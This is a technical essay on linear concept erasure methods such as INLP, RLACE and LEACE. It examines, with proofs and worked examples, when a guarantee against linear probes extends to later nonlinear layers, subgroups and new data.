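# What linear guardedness implies for later nonlinear layers of a network

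## Linear concept erasure and what its guarantee states

Linear concept erasure is a family of methods for editing a neural network's internal activations so that no linear model can predict a chosen property from them, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Fairness researchers use it to try to build classifiers whose decisions on hiring or loans do not depend on gender or race. Interpretability researchers use it to test whether a network relies on a property, by deleting the property and observing how the output changes. Both groups care about the network's final predictions, and there are usually further layers, most of them nonlinear, between the edited activations and those predictions.

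### Terms and the standard pipeline

At each layer, a network computes a vector $X$, called the representation, from its input. The concept $Z$ is the labelled property that someone wants to remove from the representation. An eraser is a function that removes the concept from a representation. A linear eraser is an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift. A probe is a classifier trained on a representation to test whether it predicts $Z$. The head is the final classifier, which turns a representation into a task prediction.

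The usual test case is Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labeled with each person's gender and profession. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) ran the biographies through BERT, a language model whose weights they left unchanged, and took one vector per biography from its last layer. They fitted an eraser for gender, applied it to every vector, and trained a logistic regression to predict profession from the erased vectors. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) describe the hope that the profession predictions will not depend on gender because gender is no longer in the representation. They add that several earlier papers, including some of their own, relied on this without proof.

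### Three erasers

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict $Z$, projects the data onto the directions that the classifier ignores, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until no new classifier beats chance. On word vectors for male-biased and female-biased words, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%. A network with one small hidden layer still predicted gender from the projected vectors with 85.0% accuracy. This did not surprise the researchers, because INLP targets only linear classifiers.

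Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure, or RLACE, comes from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) and turns the search into a game. One player is a linear predictor $\theta$ that tries to recover the concept label $y_n$ of each example $x_n$. The other is a projection matrix $P$ that removes a fixed number of directions and tries to make the predictor fail. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) gives the objective as

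$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P}\ \sum_{n} \ell(y_n,\ \theta^{\top} P x_n).$$

The algorithm alternates gradient steps for the two players over a relaxed set of matrices and finally rounds $P$ to an orthogonal projection.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, needs no search at all. Belrose and colleagues derived a closed formula:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Here $W$ is the whitening matrix, which rescales the data to vary equally in every direction, and $W^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, which undoes the rescaling. The matrix $\Pi$ projects onto the column space of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ contains the covariances between the components of $X$ and the concept labels. From right to left, the formula centres a point, whitens it, picks out the part that covaries with the labels, returns that part to the original scale and subtracts it. For a concept with two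 values, the subtracted part is one-dimensional.

Among all affine maps that leave no covariance with $Z$, LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change to the data. It can do this because it isn't restricted to orthogonal projections. Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with two independent fair signs, $X_1$ and $Z$, and a second feature $X_2 = X_1 + Z$. Deleting $X_2$ removes the concept with a mean squared change of 2. Replacing $X_2$ with $X_1$ also removes it, but with a change of only 1, because it keeps the part of $X_2$ that is independent of $Z$. The difference can be large in practice. When they erased 18 part-of-speech tags from a layer of BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left a classifier above majority accuracy, while LEACE removed only 17.

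### V-information and linear guardedness

To say what such an edit achieves, one needs a measure of how much a limited predictor can learn about $Z$ from $X$. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied it. Fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, each of which outputs a probability distribution over the values of $Z$, either from an input $x$ or from no input, written $\varnothing$. Then define

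$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f(Z \mid X)\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f(Z \mid \varnothing)\right].$$

The V-information from $X$ to $Z$, written $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z)$, is $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X)$, the amount by which access to $X$ lowers the best expected log loss a predictor from $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve. Xu and colleagues require every family to include the option of ignoring the input, so V-information is never negative. It equals Shannon mutual information when $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, and is then zero exactly when $X$ and $Z$ are independent. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only log-linear models (an affine function followed by a softmax, or logistic regression when $Z$ has two values), V-information can be zero even when mutual information is at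 its maximum.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell define a representation as guarded, up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$, when its V-information about $Z$ is below $\varepsilon$. Belrose and colleagues widen the definition from log loss to every non-negative loss that is convex in the prediction. That takes in squared error and the hinge loss as well, though not the plain count of misclassified examples, and so the older accuracy-based definition in the INLP paper is a different property with its own consequences for two-class heads. With $Z$ written as a vector that has a 1 in the position of the true class and 0 elsewhere, and every class having positive probability, they prove that five conditions are equivalent:

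1. $X$ linearly guards $Z$: under any convex loss, no other random vector would leave the best affine predictor of $Z$ with a higher expected loss.
2. For every convex loss, no affine predictor $b + AX$ does better than the best constant.
3. Every class has the same mean, $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = z] = \mathbb{E}[X]$.
4. The covariance between any coordinate of $X$ and any coordinate of $Z$ is zero.
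5. Every affine function of $X$ has the same average in every class, a property known as statistical parity.

Equal class means are the condition that one can check by averaging, and the step from there to guardedness is short. Take any affine predictor $b + Ax$ and any convex loss $\mathcal{L}$. Split the expected loss by class:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(b + AX, Z)\right] = \sum_z \Pr(Z = z)\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(b + AX, z) \mid Z = z\right].$$

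Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Applied inside each class, it gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(b + AX, Z)\right] \ \ge\ \sum_z \Pr(Z = z)\ \mathcal{L}\left(b + A\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = z],\ z\right).$$

If the class means all equal $\mathbb{E}[X]$, the right-hand side becomes the loss of a predictor that outputs the constant $b + A\,\mathbb{E}[X]$ for every input. The best constant predictor has a loss at least as low, so the affine predictor cannot beat it.

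The proof requires an affine predictor because averaging an affine function's outputs gives the same result as applying the function to the average input. The average output within a class is therefore $b + A\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = z]$. For a nonlinear function $g$, the average of $g(X)$ within a class also depends on the spread and shape of the class, which can differ between classes with equal means.

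The converse is also quick to prove. Suppose the best constant predictor, which assigns each class $i$ its frequency $p_i$, is optimal for cross-entropy, the usual training loss of classifiers. Then the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for class $i$ is zero at that predictor. This gradient is $p_i\,\mathbb{E}[X] - p_i\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = i]$, so the class means are equal. Zero V-information for log-linear models, a condition on a single loss, therefore implies equal class means, which in turn guard $Z$ under every convex loss.

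The remaining conditions are equivalent restatements. The covariance between component $i$ of $X$ and the indicator of class $j$ equals $\Pr(Z = j)$ times the gap between the class mean and the overall mean of that component, so each is zero when the other is. An affine eraser $x \mapsto Mx + c$ changes the covariance from $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to $M\Sigma_{XZ}$, so it achieves guardedness exactly when $M\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$. Many matrices satisfy this condition, including those of three earlier methods whose inventors had not proved it. Of these matrices, LEACE uses the one that changes the data least. Parity holds for the average of an affine score, but not necessarily for the share of people whose score lies above a cut-off, because applying a cut-off is not an affine function.

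### The four-point dataset

A dataset of four equally likely points illustrates this. The points $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ have $Z = 1$, while $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ have $Z = 0$. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell draw the same arrangement as four clusters, one in each quadrant of the plane.

The classes $Z = 1$ and $Z = 0$ have the same mean, since $\tfrac12(1, 1) + \tfrac12(-1, -1) = (0, 0)$ and $\tfrac12(1, -1) + \tfrac12(-1, 1) = (0, 0)$. The covariance of the first coordinate with $Z$ is $\tfrac14(1) + \tfrac14(-1) = 0$, since only the points with $Z = 1$ contribute, and the second coordinate gives the same sum. An affine function $b + a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$ takes the values $b \pm (a_1 + a_2)$ in the class $Z = 1$ and $b \pm (a_1 - a_2)$ in the class $Z = 0$, so its average is $b$ in both.

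For the loss, take squared error with $Z$ as the target. Write $u = a_1 + a_2$ and $v = a_1 - a_2$. The expected loss works out as

$$\tfrac12\left[(b - 1)^2 + b^2 + u^2 + v^2\right].$$

The slopes appear in the loss only as $u^2 + v^2$, which is never negative, so the minimum is at $u = v = 0$ and $b = \tfrac12$. There the predictor is constant and the loss is $\tfrac14$. The best logistic regression on these points is also constant: it outputs $\tfrac12$ everywhere and has a log loss of one bit per example.

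$X$ still determines $Z$ completely, because the product $x_1x_2$ is $+1$ at both points with $Z = 1$ and $-1$ at both points with $Z = 0$. The mutual information between $X$ and $Z$ is one bit, the maximum for a balanced two-valued concept, while the V-information for log-linear models is zero. LEACE would leave this dataset unchanged, because $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is already zero and the formula returns $r(x) = x$.

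### Which guarantees pass to later layers

Suppose first that the representation $X$ were independent of the concept $Z$. Let $t$ be any later computation. For any set $B$ of outputs, $t(X)$ falls in $B$ exactly when $X$ falls in the set of inputs that $t$ maps to $B$. By independence, the probability of this is the same for every value of $Z$, so $t(X)$ is also independent of $Z$. The same holds for any computation that follows $t$, at any depth, as long as no later layer receives other inputs that depend on $Z$. More generally, the data-processing inequality, $I(t(X); Z) \le I(X; Z)$, states that computation on $X$ cannot increase its mutual information with $Z$. For this reason, some erasers are designed to achieve full independence, although this also removes other information.

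V-information does not obey the data processing inequality, and Xu and colleagues count that as a merit of their definition. With unlimited computation, an encrypted message carries as much information about its subject as the plain text, but a family $\mathcal{V}$ of ordinary language-processing models can use almost none of it until the message is decrypted. Thus $I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X) \to Y) > I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) \approx 0$, where $X$ is the encrypted message, $t$ is the decryption algorithm and $Y$ is the label to predict. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, the processing only makes existing information more usable. Xu and colleagues add that representation learning as a whole depends on this effect, because it aims to compute features from which a simple classifier can predict what it could not predict from the raw input.

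The same fact is a problem for erasure, because the layers after an eraser belong to a network whose training rewarded making information usable. On the four-point dataset, a later layer that computes $t(x) = x_1x_2$ raises the V-information from zero to one bit, and a logistic regression on the output can then predict $Z$ with arbitrarily high confidence.

When does a guarantee carry over, then? Let $r$ be a predictor that reads the output of $t$ and tries to recover $Z$. Run one after the other, the two form a single function of the original representation, $r(t(x))$, or $r \circ t$ for short. Suppose this composite belongs to $\mathcal{V}$ for every $r$ in some family $\mathcal{R}$ of possible readers. Then any loss that a reader attains on $t(X)$ is a loss that some member of $\mathcal{V}$ attains on $X$, so $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X) \le H_{\mathcal{R}}(Z \mid t(X))$. Both families contain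 the constant predictors, and it follows that

$$I_{\mathcal{R}}(t(X) \to Z) \ \le\ I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z).$$

If the right-hand side is zero, so is the left. For every kind of later layer, then, a guarantee against a family $\mathcal{V}$ covers a downstream function $t$ followed by a predictor $r$ only if $r \circ t$ is in $\mathcal{V}$.

The guarantee covers later layers that are affine. A composition of affine functions is affine, so any number of such layers can follow the eraser and a log-linear classifier at the end gains nothing from them. The guarantee does not cover a layer that computes $x_1x_2$, because no affine function of $x$ equals the product. A layer outside the guarantee does not necessarily leak the concept. For example, $\max(0, x_1)$ is not affine, but it reveals nothing about $Z$ on the four-point dataset, since $x_1$ on its own is independent of $Z$. Whether such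 a layer leaks depends on both the layer and the data.

Belrose and colleagues attach much the same condition to erasure itself. They write that if no classifier in $\mathcal{V}$ can beat a constant predictor, then the model cannot use $Z$ either, "at least if $\mathcal{V}$ is expressive enough relative to" the model. An affine family is not expressive relative to a deep network. They hope that linear erasure might suffice anyway because interpretability research has often found that networks encode features in linear subspaces. That is a claim about what trained networks tend to do, and only measurement can support it.

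### One distribution, one fitting sample

Guardedness is a property of the fixed distribution of $X$ and $Z$ used in the expectations so far, and a different population can lack it. If only the share of examples with $Z = 1$ changes, say from 50% to 90%, guardedness survives because the class means stay the same. A change in the distribution within a class can break it. If $(1, 1)$ becomes twice as common as $(-1, -1)$ in the four-point dataset, the mean of the class $Z = 1$ moves from $(0, 0)$ to $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ while the other class mean doesn't move. A linear predictor then beats the constant, although the eraser and the four points are the same as before.

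Subgroups are the most common case of a changed distribution. Of the four points, the two with $x_1 = 1$ are $(1, 1)$ with $Z = 1$ and $(1, -1)$ with $Z = 0$, so within this subgroup the second coordinate predicts $Z$ perfectly. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues warned in the INLP paper that guardedness holds "in expectation over an entire dataset", and that gender might be recoverable among nurses even if it is guarded over all professions together. They therefore changed their algorithm to train each round's gender classifier on the members of a single, randomly chosen profession.

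*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the conflict is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a dataset are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. A score that averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, regardless of gender, averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. Linear guardedness for gender requires those two averages to be equal. If the erased score still separates nurses from surgeons by 1 within each gender, it must average 0.6 lower for women than for men within each profession, so it carries information about gender there. The paper proves more generally that when task and concept are associated and a representation keeps a linear signal for the task, the representation cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within every task class.

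They measured the effect on 19,237 chest radiographs, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as the task and the presence of a chest tube as the concept. In one analysis they fitted LEACE on the same images they then tested, to rule out sampling error as the cause of any leak. A logistic regression that was also given the diagnosis still ranked tube status slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.564 among images without pneumothorax and 0.530 among images with it. AUROC is the probability that a random image with a tube ranks above a random image without one, so guessing scores 0.5. The leak is small, and the overall guarantee does not cover leaks within a diagnosis group.

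The other limitation is that the true data distribution is unknown. LEACE computes its means and covariances from a finite sample and makes the class means exactly equal on that sample. A logistic regression trained to its optimum on the same erased data must therefore output a constant, with an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This follows from the formula, so it would happen with any dataset. A practitioner who fits an eraser, trains a linear probe on the same data and finds it at chance has confirmed that the code runs correctly, but has no evidence from this check about new data.

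He and colleagues found that after erasure with LEACE, linear classifiers could still recover a little of the concept from new data, and nonlinear networks could recover much more. They applied LEACE to embeddings of CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs labeled for attributes such as smiling or eyeglasses. They used four image encoders and 85 pairs of task and concept, and no person appeared in both the eraser's fitting sample and the test data. The in-sample linear probe scored exactly 0.5 in every run. Linear classifiers trained on other erased images and tested on new people averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder. Small nonlinear networks trained and tested the same way averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

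The linear leak has a simple source. The eraser removes the direction in which the two class means differ in its sample, and that direction is an estimate. In whitened coordinates, each coordinate of the estimated difference carries noise with a variance of about $1/(n\,p(1 - p))$, where $n$ is the sample size and $p$ the share of examples with the concept. After erasure, the true means still differ by roughly the noise in the other $d - 1$ directions, a gap with squared length of about

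$$\frac{d - 1}{n\,p(1 - p)}.$$

He and colleagues point out that this does not depend on the concept's initial strength, provided it was strong compared with the noise. For normally distributed classes, the gap would allow a linear score to reach an AUROC of up to about $\Phi\big(\sqrt{(d - 1)/(2n\,p(1 - p))}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They treat this figure as a rough upper reference because an attacker must also estimate the leftover direction. In their CelebA runs, the eraser was fitted on around 93,000 images in 768 dimensions, and the formula gives 0.55 for an evenly split attribute, close to what they observed. For the radiographs, with about 11,000 images per run and a tube in only 7% of them, it gives 0.76. A linear guarantee is therefore least trustworthy when the concept is rare or the sample is small relative to the number of dimensions.

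If the eraser is fitted on exactly the data that need protection, its guarantee covers those data. This requires concept labels for all of them, and the guarantee doesn't extend to inputs that arrive later, as they normally do for a deployed classifier.

INLP and RLACE are approximate even before any of this comes in, since a search that stops early leaves something behind. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell report that log-linear models scored up to 2% above majority accuracy on gender after RLACE. For V-information measured on a sample, Xu and colleagues bound the distance to the true value. If the log-probabilities that the predictors assign lie between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ the error on $N$ examples is at most

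$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $\mathfrak{R}_N$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random noise. It typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so small families such as the linear one allow much better estimates than large networks do. The bound presupposes a representation that does not itself depend on the sample, which is not true of an eraser fitted to that sample, and it presupposes that past and future examples come from one source. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) makes this second assumption explicit for V-information in practice: the data that select the best predictor and the held-out data that score it must have the same distribution.

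### Recovering a concept and using it

Discussions of erasure can easily confuse the claim that a classifier no longer uses gender with the claim that nobody can recover gender from the representation. Belrose and colleagues concede that what it means for a model to use a concept is often vague, so they rely on a necessary condition: if a model uses $Z$, its outputs, and therefore its hidden states, share information with $Z$. The argument for erasure infers from this that a model doesn't use $Z$ if its hidden states share no information with $Z$. This inference is valid when "no information" means independence. If it means only linear guardedness, the argument needs the composition test.

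In the four-point dataset, the vector determines $Z$ completely, yet every linear probe on it is at chance. A head that outputs the sign of $x_1$ makes predictions that are independent of $Z$, while a head that outputs the sign of $x_1x_2$ reproduces $Z$ without error. Therefore, neither a linear probe's failure nor a nonlinear probe's success establishes whether a nonlinear head's predictions depend on $Z$.

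Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell measured both how much gender information an ordinarily trained classifier leaks and how much one could leak in their experiments on the biographies. For the first measurement, they trained a profession classifier on the erased vectors in the normal way and then tried to predict gender from its output. To estimate how much a classifier of that form could leak, they trained the classifier and the gender predictor together, so that the classifier's output labels stopped meaning professions and became whatever labels best predicted gender. A high value in this second measurement shows that a leaking classifier exists, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

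Even when the final predictions depend on $Z$, this is only weak evidence that the network uses the concept, because the task itself may be associated with it. In the radiographs, 88% of the images with a chest tube also show pneumothorax, against 11% of those without. The correct diagnosis alone predicts tube status with an AUROC of 0.886. The predictions of a perfect diagnostic model would therefore be strongly associated with chest tubes even if the model did not use them.

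## A linear classifier with two classes

The simplest layer that can follow an eraser is a linear classifier with two labels, such as one that sorts biographies into nurses and physicians. It computes a score $\theta^{\top}x + \phi$ from the erased vector $x$ and outputs the label $\hat{Y} = 1$ if the score is positive and $\hat{Y} = 0$ otherwise. The score is an affine function of $x$, so linear guardedness holds for it too. Thresholding the score at zero to get the label is not affine, so someone who sees only the labels might still learn about gender.

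In their paper on log-linear guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the classifier's labels cannot leak more about a two-valued concept than the erased representation does. The main assumption concerns how accurately a linear classifier can predict the concept, whereas RLACE and LEACE work on a different quantity.

### Theorem 3.2

An ordinary logistic regression can output any probability between 0 and 1. The theorem uses a coarser family of predictors. Fix a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. A $\delta$-discretized log-linear model computes $p = \sigma(\alpha^{\top}x + \gamma)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and then replaces $p$ with one of two values:

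$$\rho_\delta(p) = \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if } p \ge \tfrac12 \\ 1 - \delta & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The result is the model's probability for one value of $Z$, and the other value gets the remainder. With $\delta = 0.9$, for example, every prediction assigns probability 0.9 to one value and 0.1 to the other. The family of all such models is $\mathcal{V}^\delta$.

The proof uses a lemma that composing two $\delta$-discretized models gives a single $\delta$-discretized model of $x$. Suppose a second model reads the label $\hat{Y}$ and predicts $Z$. Since $\hat{Y}$ is either 0 or 1, the second model's probability before rounding, $\sigma(\alpha\hat{Y} + \beta)$, takes only two values, $a = \sigma(\beta)$ on one side of the classifier's cut-off and $b = \sigma(\alpha + \beta)$ on the other. If $a$ and $b$ lie on the same side of $\tfrac12$, rounding makes them equal, and a model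 with zero weights gives the same constant prediction. If $a$ is below $\tfrac12$ and $b$ above it, the rounded prediction is $\delta$ where the score is positive and $1 - \delta$ elsewhere, which a single model with weights $\theta$ and intercept $\phi$ reproduces. If $a$ is above and $b$ below, a model with weights $-\theta$ and intercept $-\phi$ reproduces the prediction. The lemma assumes that no point lies exactly on the cut-off, which rules out ties.

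Theorem 3.2 states that if $I_{\mathcal{V}^\delta}(X \to Z) < \varepsilon$ for the erased representation $X$, then $I_{\mathcal{V}^\delta}(\hat{Y} \to Z) < \varepsilon$ as well. It follows in three steps:

1. Take any predictor in $\mathcal{V}^\delta$ that reads the label. By the lemma, some predictor in $\mathcal{V}^\delta$ reads $X$ and makes the same predictions, so it has the same loss.
2. The lowest loss attainable from $X$ is therefore no higher than the lowest loss attainable from the label: $H_{\mathcal{V}^\delta}(Z \mid X) \le H_{\mathcal{V}^\delta}(Z \mid \hat{Y})$.
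3. The loss without any input, $H_{\mathcal{V}^\delta}(Z)$, is the same in both cases. Subtracting each side from it gives $I_{\mathcal{V}^\delta}(\hat{Y} \to Z) \le I_{\mathcal{V}^\delta}(X \to Z) < \varepsilon$.

Two-class labels pass the composition test from the previous section. The label records which side of one flat boundary a point lies on, so a function applied to the label can only rename the two sides.

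The argument also covers a classifier that outputs its probability $\sigma(\theta^{\top}x + \phi)$, as long as whoever predicts $Z$ from it uses a single cut-off. Because $\sigma$ is increasing, a cut-off on the probability is equivalent to one on the score. The argument does not extend to predictions that use two cut-offs. On the four-point dataset, the score $x_1 + x_2$ is 2 or −2 when $Z = 1$ and 0 when $Z = 0$, so cut-offs at −1 and 1 on the score recover $Z$ exactly.

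It helps to work out what information measured by $\mathcal{V}^\delta$ amounts to. Let $m$ be the larger of $\delta$ and $1 - \delta$. A model that gives probability $m$ to its guess has a log loss of $-\log m$ when the guess is right and $-\log(1 - m)$ when it is wrong, so its expected loss depends only on how often it is right. Write $A(Z \mid X)$ for the highest accuracy that any linear classifier reaches and $A(Z)$ for the accuracy of the best constant guess. Then

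$$I_{\mathcal{V}^\delta}(X \to Z) = \big(A(Z \mid X) - A(Z)\big)\,\log\frac{m}{1 - m}.$$

So Theorem 3.2 is about accuracy, though it is written in the notation of information theory. It does not use the V-information of ordinary log-linear models, which is zero exactly when the class means are equal.

### Accuracy-based guardedness and the independence gap

Ravfogel and colleagues also define guardedness directly in terms of accuracy. A representation has accuracy-based guardedness at level $\varepsilon$ if $A(Z \mid X) - A(Z) < \varepsilon$, that is, if no linear classifier is more accurate than the best constant guess by $\varepsilon$ or more.

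The motivating example for the second definition is a model that gives probability $\tfrac12 + \Delta$ to the correct value of $Z$ on every example of a balanced dataset. Its accuracy is perfect, yet for a tiny $\Delta$ its log loss is barely below one bit. A single model can therefore combine perfect accuracy with a high loss, but guardedness concerns the best model in the family. Multiplying this model's weights by a large number would bring its loss close to zero, so perfect accuracy and zero V-information cannot occur together when the weights are unbounded, although any lower accuracy is compatible with zero V-information.

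To measure what the labels give away, Ravfogel and colleagues use the independence gap, which compares how often each label occurs in the two concept groups:

$$\mathrm{GAP} = \sum_{y} \big|\Pr(\hat{Y} = y \mid Z = 1) - \Pr(\hat{Y} = y \mid Z = 0)\big|.$$

With two labels, the two terms of the sum are equal. If a share $p_1$ of one group and a share $p_0$ of the other receive the label 1, the gap is $2|p_1 - p_0|$, which ranges from 0 to 2.

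Proposition 4.4 states that if half of the examples have $Z = 1$ and the representation has accuracy-based guardedness at level $\varepsilon$, then the gap of every linear two-class classifier is at most $4\varepsilon$. For the proof, treat the label as a guess at $Z$. With balanced groups this guess has accuracy

$$\tfrac12 p_1 + \tfrac12(1 - p_0) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_1 - p_0).$$

If $p_1$ is smaller than $p_0$, guessing the opposite of the label has accuracy $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_0 - p_1)$. Both guesses are linear classifiers of $X$, so by assumption neither has an advantage of $\varepsilon$ or more over the constant guess's accuracy of $\tfrac12$. Hence $\tfrac12|p_1 - p_0| < \varepsilon$. The gap is four times the left-hand side, so it is below $4\varepsilon$. The factor of four cannot be reduced, because the most accurate linear guess at $Z$ always has a gap of exactly four times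 its advantage.

An $\varepsilon$ of 0.02, for instance, means that the shares of women and men who receive the label "nurse" differ by at most 4 percentage points. The proposition requires balance only over the whole dataset, so the bound still holds if women are 90% of the nurses and 10% of the physicians. But if the two professions are equally common, a classifier that stays within the 4-point limit can label at most 62% of the people correctly.

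### Equal class means do not bound accuracy

Both results assume a bound on accuracy, which equal class means do not guarantee. Two constructed examples show this. On the four-point dataset, where the class means are equal, consider a classifier that outputs 1 when $x_1 + x_2$ is above 1, which happens only at $(1, 1)$. The label predicts $Z$ incorrectly only at $(-1, -1)$, so its accuracy is 75%. It carries about 0.31 bits of Shannon information about $Z$. Half of the group $Z = 1$ and none of the group $Z = 0$ receive the label 1, so the gap is 1. No linear rule classifies all four points correctly, so the best advantage is 0.25, and the gap is exactly four times that.

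The other example is one-dimensional. When $Z = 1$, $X$ is $+1$ with probability 0.99 and $-99$ with probability 0.01. When $Z = 0$, the signs are reversed. Both class means are zero, since $0.99 \times 1 = 0.01 \times 99$, so LEACE would change nothing. But the sign of $X$ predicts $Z$ with 99% accuracy, and a classifier that outputs the sign has an independence gap of 1.96. Making the outliers rarer and moving them further out brings the accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%.

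Minimizing a convex loss doesn't find this rule because the rule's rare errors are very large. With weight 1 on $X$, logistic regression has a loss of 0.45 bits on the 99% of examples it classifies correctly and about 143 bits on the other 1%, for an average of 1.88 bits. The constant guess has a loss of 1 bit. A smaller weight shrinks both the gains and the penalties, and at a weight of 0.01 the average is still 1.002 bits. Accuracy counts every error equally, however far the point lies on the wrong side of the boundary.

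The trade-off is exact when groups are balanced. Let $s$ be any affine score, and count its distance from zero as positive where the classifier is right and negative where it is wrong. With equal class means, this signed distance averages to zero. *LEACE* supplies the general proof that no convex loss can then improve on a constant. The zero average also fixes the error rate. If $D_r$ is the average distance from the cut-off among correctly classified points and $D_w$ the average among misclassified ones, the error rate is

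$$\frac{D_r}{D_r + D_w}.$$

A linear rule can therefore beat chance on such data only if the points it misclassifies lie further from the cut-off, on average, than the points it classifies correctly. For 99% accuracy, they must lie 99 times as far away on average. Real embeddings are unlikely to be that lopsided, but milder cases are easy to imagine. For example, if both classes follow normal distributions with mean zero and one has three times the standard deviation of the other, a cut-off at about 1.57 times the smaller standard deviation gives 62% accuracy.

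*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) studies this conflict for linear classifiers in general. In its example, a share $1 - \nu$ of the positive examples lies at a small positive value $M$, the remaining share $\nu$ lies at −1, and the negative examples mirror them. Classifying by sign mislabels only a share $\nu$ of the data. But if $M$ is small enough, the classifier that minimizes a standard convex loss assigns the labels the wrong way round. The switch happens at $M = \nu/(1 - \nu)$, where the class means coincide. The one-dimensional illustration above shows this switching point for $\nu = 0.01$, scaled up by a factor of 99. An eraser that equalizes class means moves the data to the point where minimizing a convex loss favours neither direction.

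Training the probe with a different convex loss would not help. Ben-David and colleagues consider classifiers with scores between $-B$ and $B$. They let $\nu$ be the share of examples on which the best classifier fails to score at least 1 on the correct side, and show that when $\nu \ge 1/(B + 1)$, no convex loss guarantees anything about the error rate of its minimizer. Balanced data with equal class means always meet this condition, because the scores, counted as positive on the correct side and negative on the wrong side, average to zero, which requires $\nu B \ge 1 - \nu$.

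This is consistent with classification calibration, a standard result by which minimizing a suitable convex loss also minimizes the number of errors. Ben-David and colleagues explain that the result is relevant only when the family of predictors contains the best possible predictor. In both examples here, the best predictor is not linear. On the four-point dataset it is the sign of $x_1x_2$, and in the one-dimensional case it assigns −99 and 1 to one class and −1 and 99 to the other.

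Probes trained in the usual way also miss linear rules that predict the concept. He et al. note that when the group means are equal, linear scores can still rank examples by the concept, even though a fully fitted logistic probe outputs a constant. In the one-dimensional case, the probe has an AUROC of 0.5 on the data used to fit it, while the unmodified value of $X$ has an AUROC of 0.98. Searching directly for the best linear rule is also impractical in general because the problem is NP-hard, as Ben-David et al. recall. A probe's accuracy therefore gives only a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, while Proposition 4.4 needs an upper bound.

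### Zero advantage and full independence

What if the premise held perfectly, with balanced groups and no advantage for any linear rule? By the calculation in the proof of Proposition 4.4, the rule that guesses $Z = 1$ inside a half-space $S$ (all points on one side of a flat boundary) has an advantage of

$$\tfrac12\big(\Pr(X \in S \mid Z = 1) - \Pr(X \in S \mid Z = 0)\big),$$

and the opposite rule has the negative of this. If neither is above zero, both are zero, so the two groups place equal probability on $S$. This holds for every half-space.

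By the Cramér-Wold theorem, the probabilities of all half-spaces determine a distribution on Euclidean space. *A Calculus Proof of the Cramér-Wold Theorem* (Lyons and Zumbrun, 2016) proves this by using these probabilities to recover the average distance from any given point to a random draw, and then using the averages to recover the distribution. Two groups that have the same probability for every half-space therefore have the same distribution, so $X$ is independent of $Z$.

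When $\varepsilon = 0$ and the groups are balanced, a guarantee against linear classifiers therefore also holds against every nonlinear one. Theorem 3.2 adds nothing in that case, because independence already protects the output of any later layer. The theorem is informative mainly when $\varepsilon > 0$, where the protection against nonlinear classifiers can disappear entirely.

To see this, extend the four-point dataset to $d$ independent fair signs, with $Z = 1$ when their product is $+1$. This is another constructed case. Flipping one sign always changes $Z$, so a linear rule gains accuracy only from inputs where the flip also changes its guess. For a linear rule, the share of such inputs equals, up to sign, the average product of the guess (coded as ±1) and that coordinate. The squares of these $d$ averages sum to at most 1, so at least one average is no larger than $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size,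 and no linear rule has an accuracy above

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{d}}.$$

For $d = 768$, the width of the standard BERT model, the limit is 51.8%. Multiplying the coordinates still recovers $Z$ without error.

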